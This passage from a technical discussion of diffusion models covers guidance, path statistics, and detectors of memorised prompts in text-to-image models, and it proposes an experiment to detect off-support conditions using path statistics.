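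Guidance changes the conclusion about perfect models because it uses the unconditional prediction. That prediction comes from $p(x)$, which averages over the training conditions and so depends on how common each one is. In the earlier example with $w=2$ and $s=0.5$, if the training conditions follow $N(0,1)$, the outputs as a whole follow $N(0,4.25)$. An unguided path that starts from the noise value 0 is straight under every condition. With a guidance scale of 2, a path from the same starting value has a deviation at $t=0.5$ of 0.24 under $c=1$ and 2.4 under $c=10$.

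A guided path can therefore indicate that a condition leads to outputs far from the overall average. It may miss a rare condition, since a rare condition can have average outputs. Users would also need to refit any density or threshold whenever they changed the guidance scale.

The clearest evidence that sampled paths can carry information about a condition comes from memorisation, in which a prompt makes the model reproduce a particular training image. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, describe a widely used warning sign that they credit to Wen and colleagues: a large difference between the conditional and unconditional score functions. In the rescaled coordinates used earlier, the corresponding difference in noise predictions is

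$$\hat\epsilon(y,c)-\hat\epsilon(y,\varnothing)=\frac{D(y,\varnothing)-D(y,c)}{\gamma},$$

where $D$ is the model's reconstruction of the clean image. When $y$ is almost pure noise, the unconditional reconstruction is close to the average of all training images. An ordinary prompt narrows the possibilities but still leaves many, so its reconstruction is also a blurred average. A memorised prompt leads straight to one image. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) gives the same account, and adds that guidance amplifies the memorised image's deviation from the average.

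Asthana and Belagiannis found that the size of the difference separates memorised from ordinary prompts better at high noise than at low noise. They attribute this to the density's curvature, which is nearly the same in all directions under strong noise, so a single length is a good summary. Under weak noise, the curvature varies with direction and the length mixes unlike quantities. Their detector therefore adds the angle between the guidance direction and the unconditional score function at low noise. Both measurements use pure noise as the input, even at low noise levels, where the network was trained on almost clean images. This mismatch may partly explain the weaker result at low noise.

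Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, tested a statistic much closer to DiffPath's. They recorded how far the state moved at each step of generation with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. They estimated each step's normal range as the mean plus or minus about three standard deviations, using a small set of generations from ordinary prompts, such as 50. Memorised prompts produced movements outside this range, and the AUROC exceeded 0.999.

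They explain the large steps by assuming that a memorised prompt makes the conditional noise prediction much longer than the unconditional one. At least for a well-trained model, this cannot be right at high noise, because the state is nearly all noise and both predictions must be about as long as that noise. The difference between the two predictions, multiplied by the guidance scale, explains the large steps better.

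This experiment meets several requirements that the tests of forecasting models do not. The conditional model is frozen, the paths come from sampling, and the normal range comes from acceptable conditions. But the experiment detects memorised prompts, which are the opposite of off-support ones because the model has learned them too well and its output is too certain. An unfamiliar prompt may leave the output vague, or the network may process it like a familiar one, and neither would necessarily produce large steps.

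### The missing experiment

None of these studies applies several path statistics and a fitted scorer to a frozen conditional model to detect off-support conditions. Tsakonas and colleagues used one statistic and flagged only large values, as did Rao and colleagues with a different target. Huang and colleagues fitted a normal range but looked for memorised prompts.

The weather and digit models would suit such a test. For each valid condition in a held-out set, the experimenter would generate outputs from the same few noise samples and record DiffPath's six sums, the straightness, and the size of the velocity at each step. The noise should be reused because the starting noise determines most of the variation in these statistics in the Gaussian example. A density fitted to the statistics from the valid conditions would then be used to score the hotspot maps, clothing and Japanese characters.

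Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to fit a density to the generated outputs alone. If this worked as well as the path statistics, the path would add nothing, as with average velocity in the example. The second is to test the detector on valid conditions with unusually uncertain outcomes, such as weather that could develop in several ways. If the detector flagged these as often as the hotspots, it would be measuring the spread of $x$ given $c$.

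The experimenter could also invert the real next map conditioned on each current map, using both matching and deliberately mismatched pairs. Finding mismatches requires the density of the next map given the current one, which is what a conditional model learns, so path statistics have a better theoretical basis for finding mismatches than for finding unusual conditions. Chen and colleagues already score photographs conditioned on a known product category, but they use denoising error along straight lines, and their defective products still belong to the stated category.
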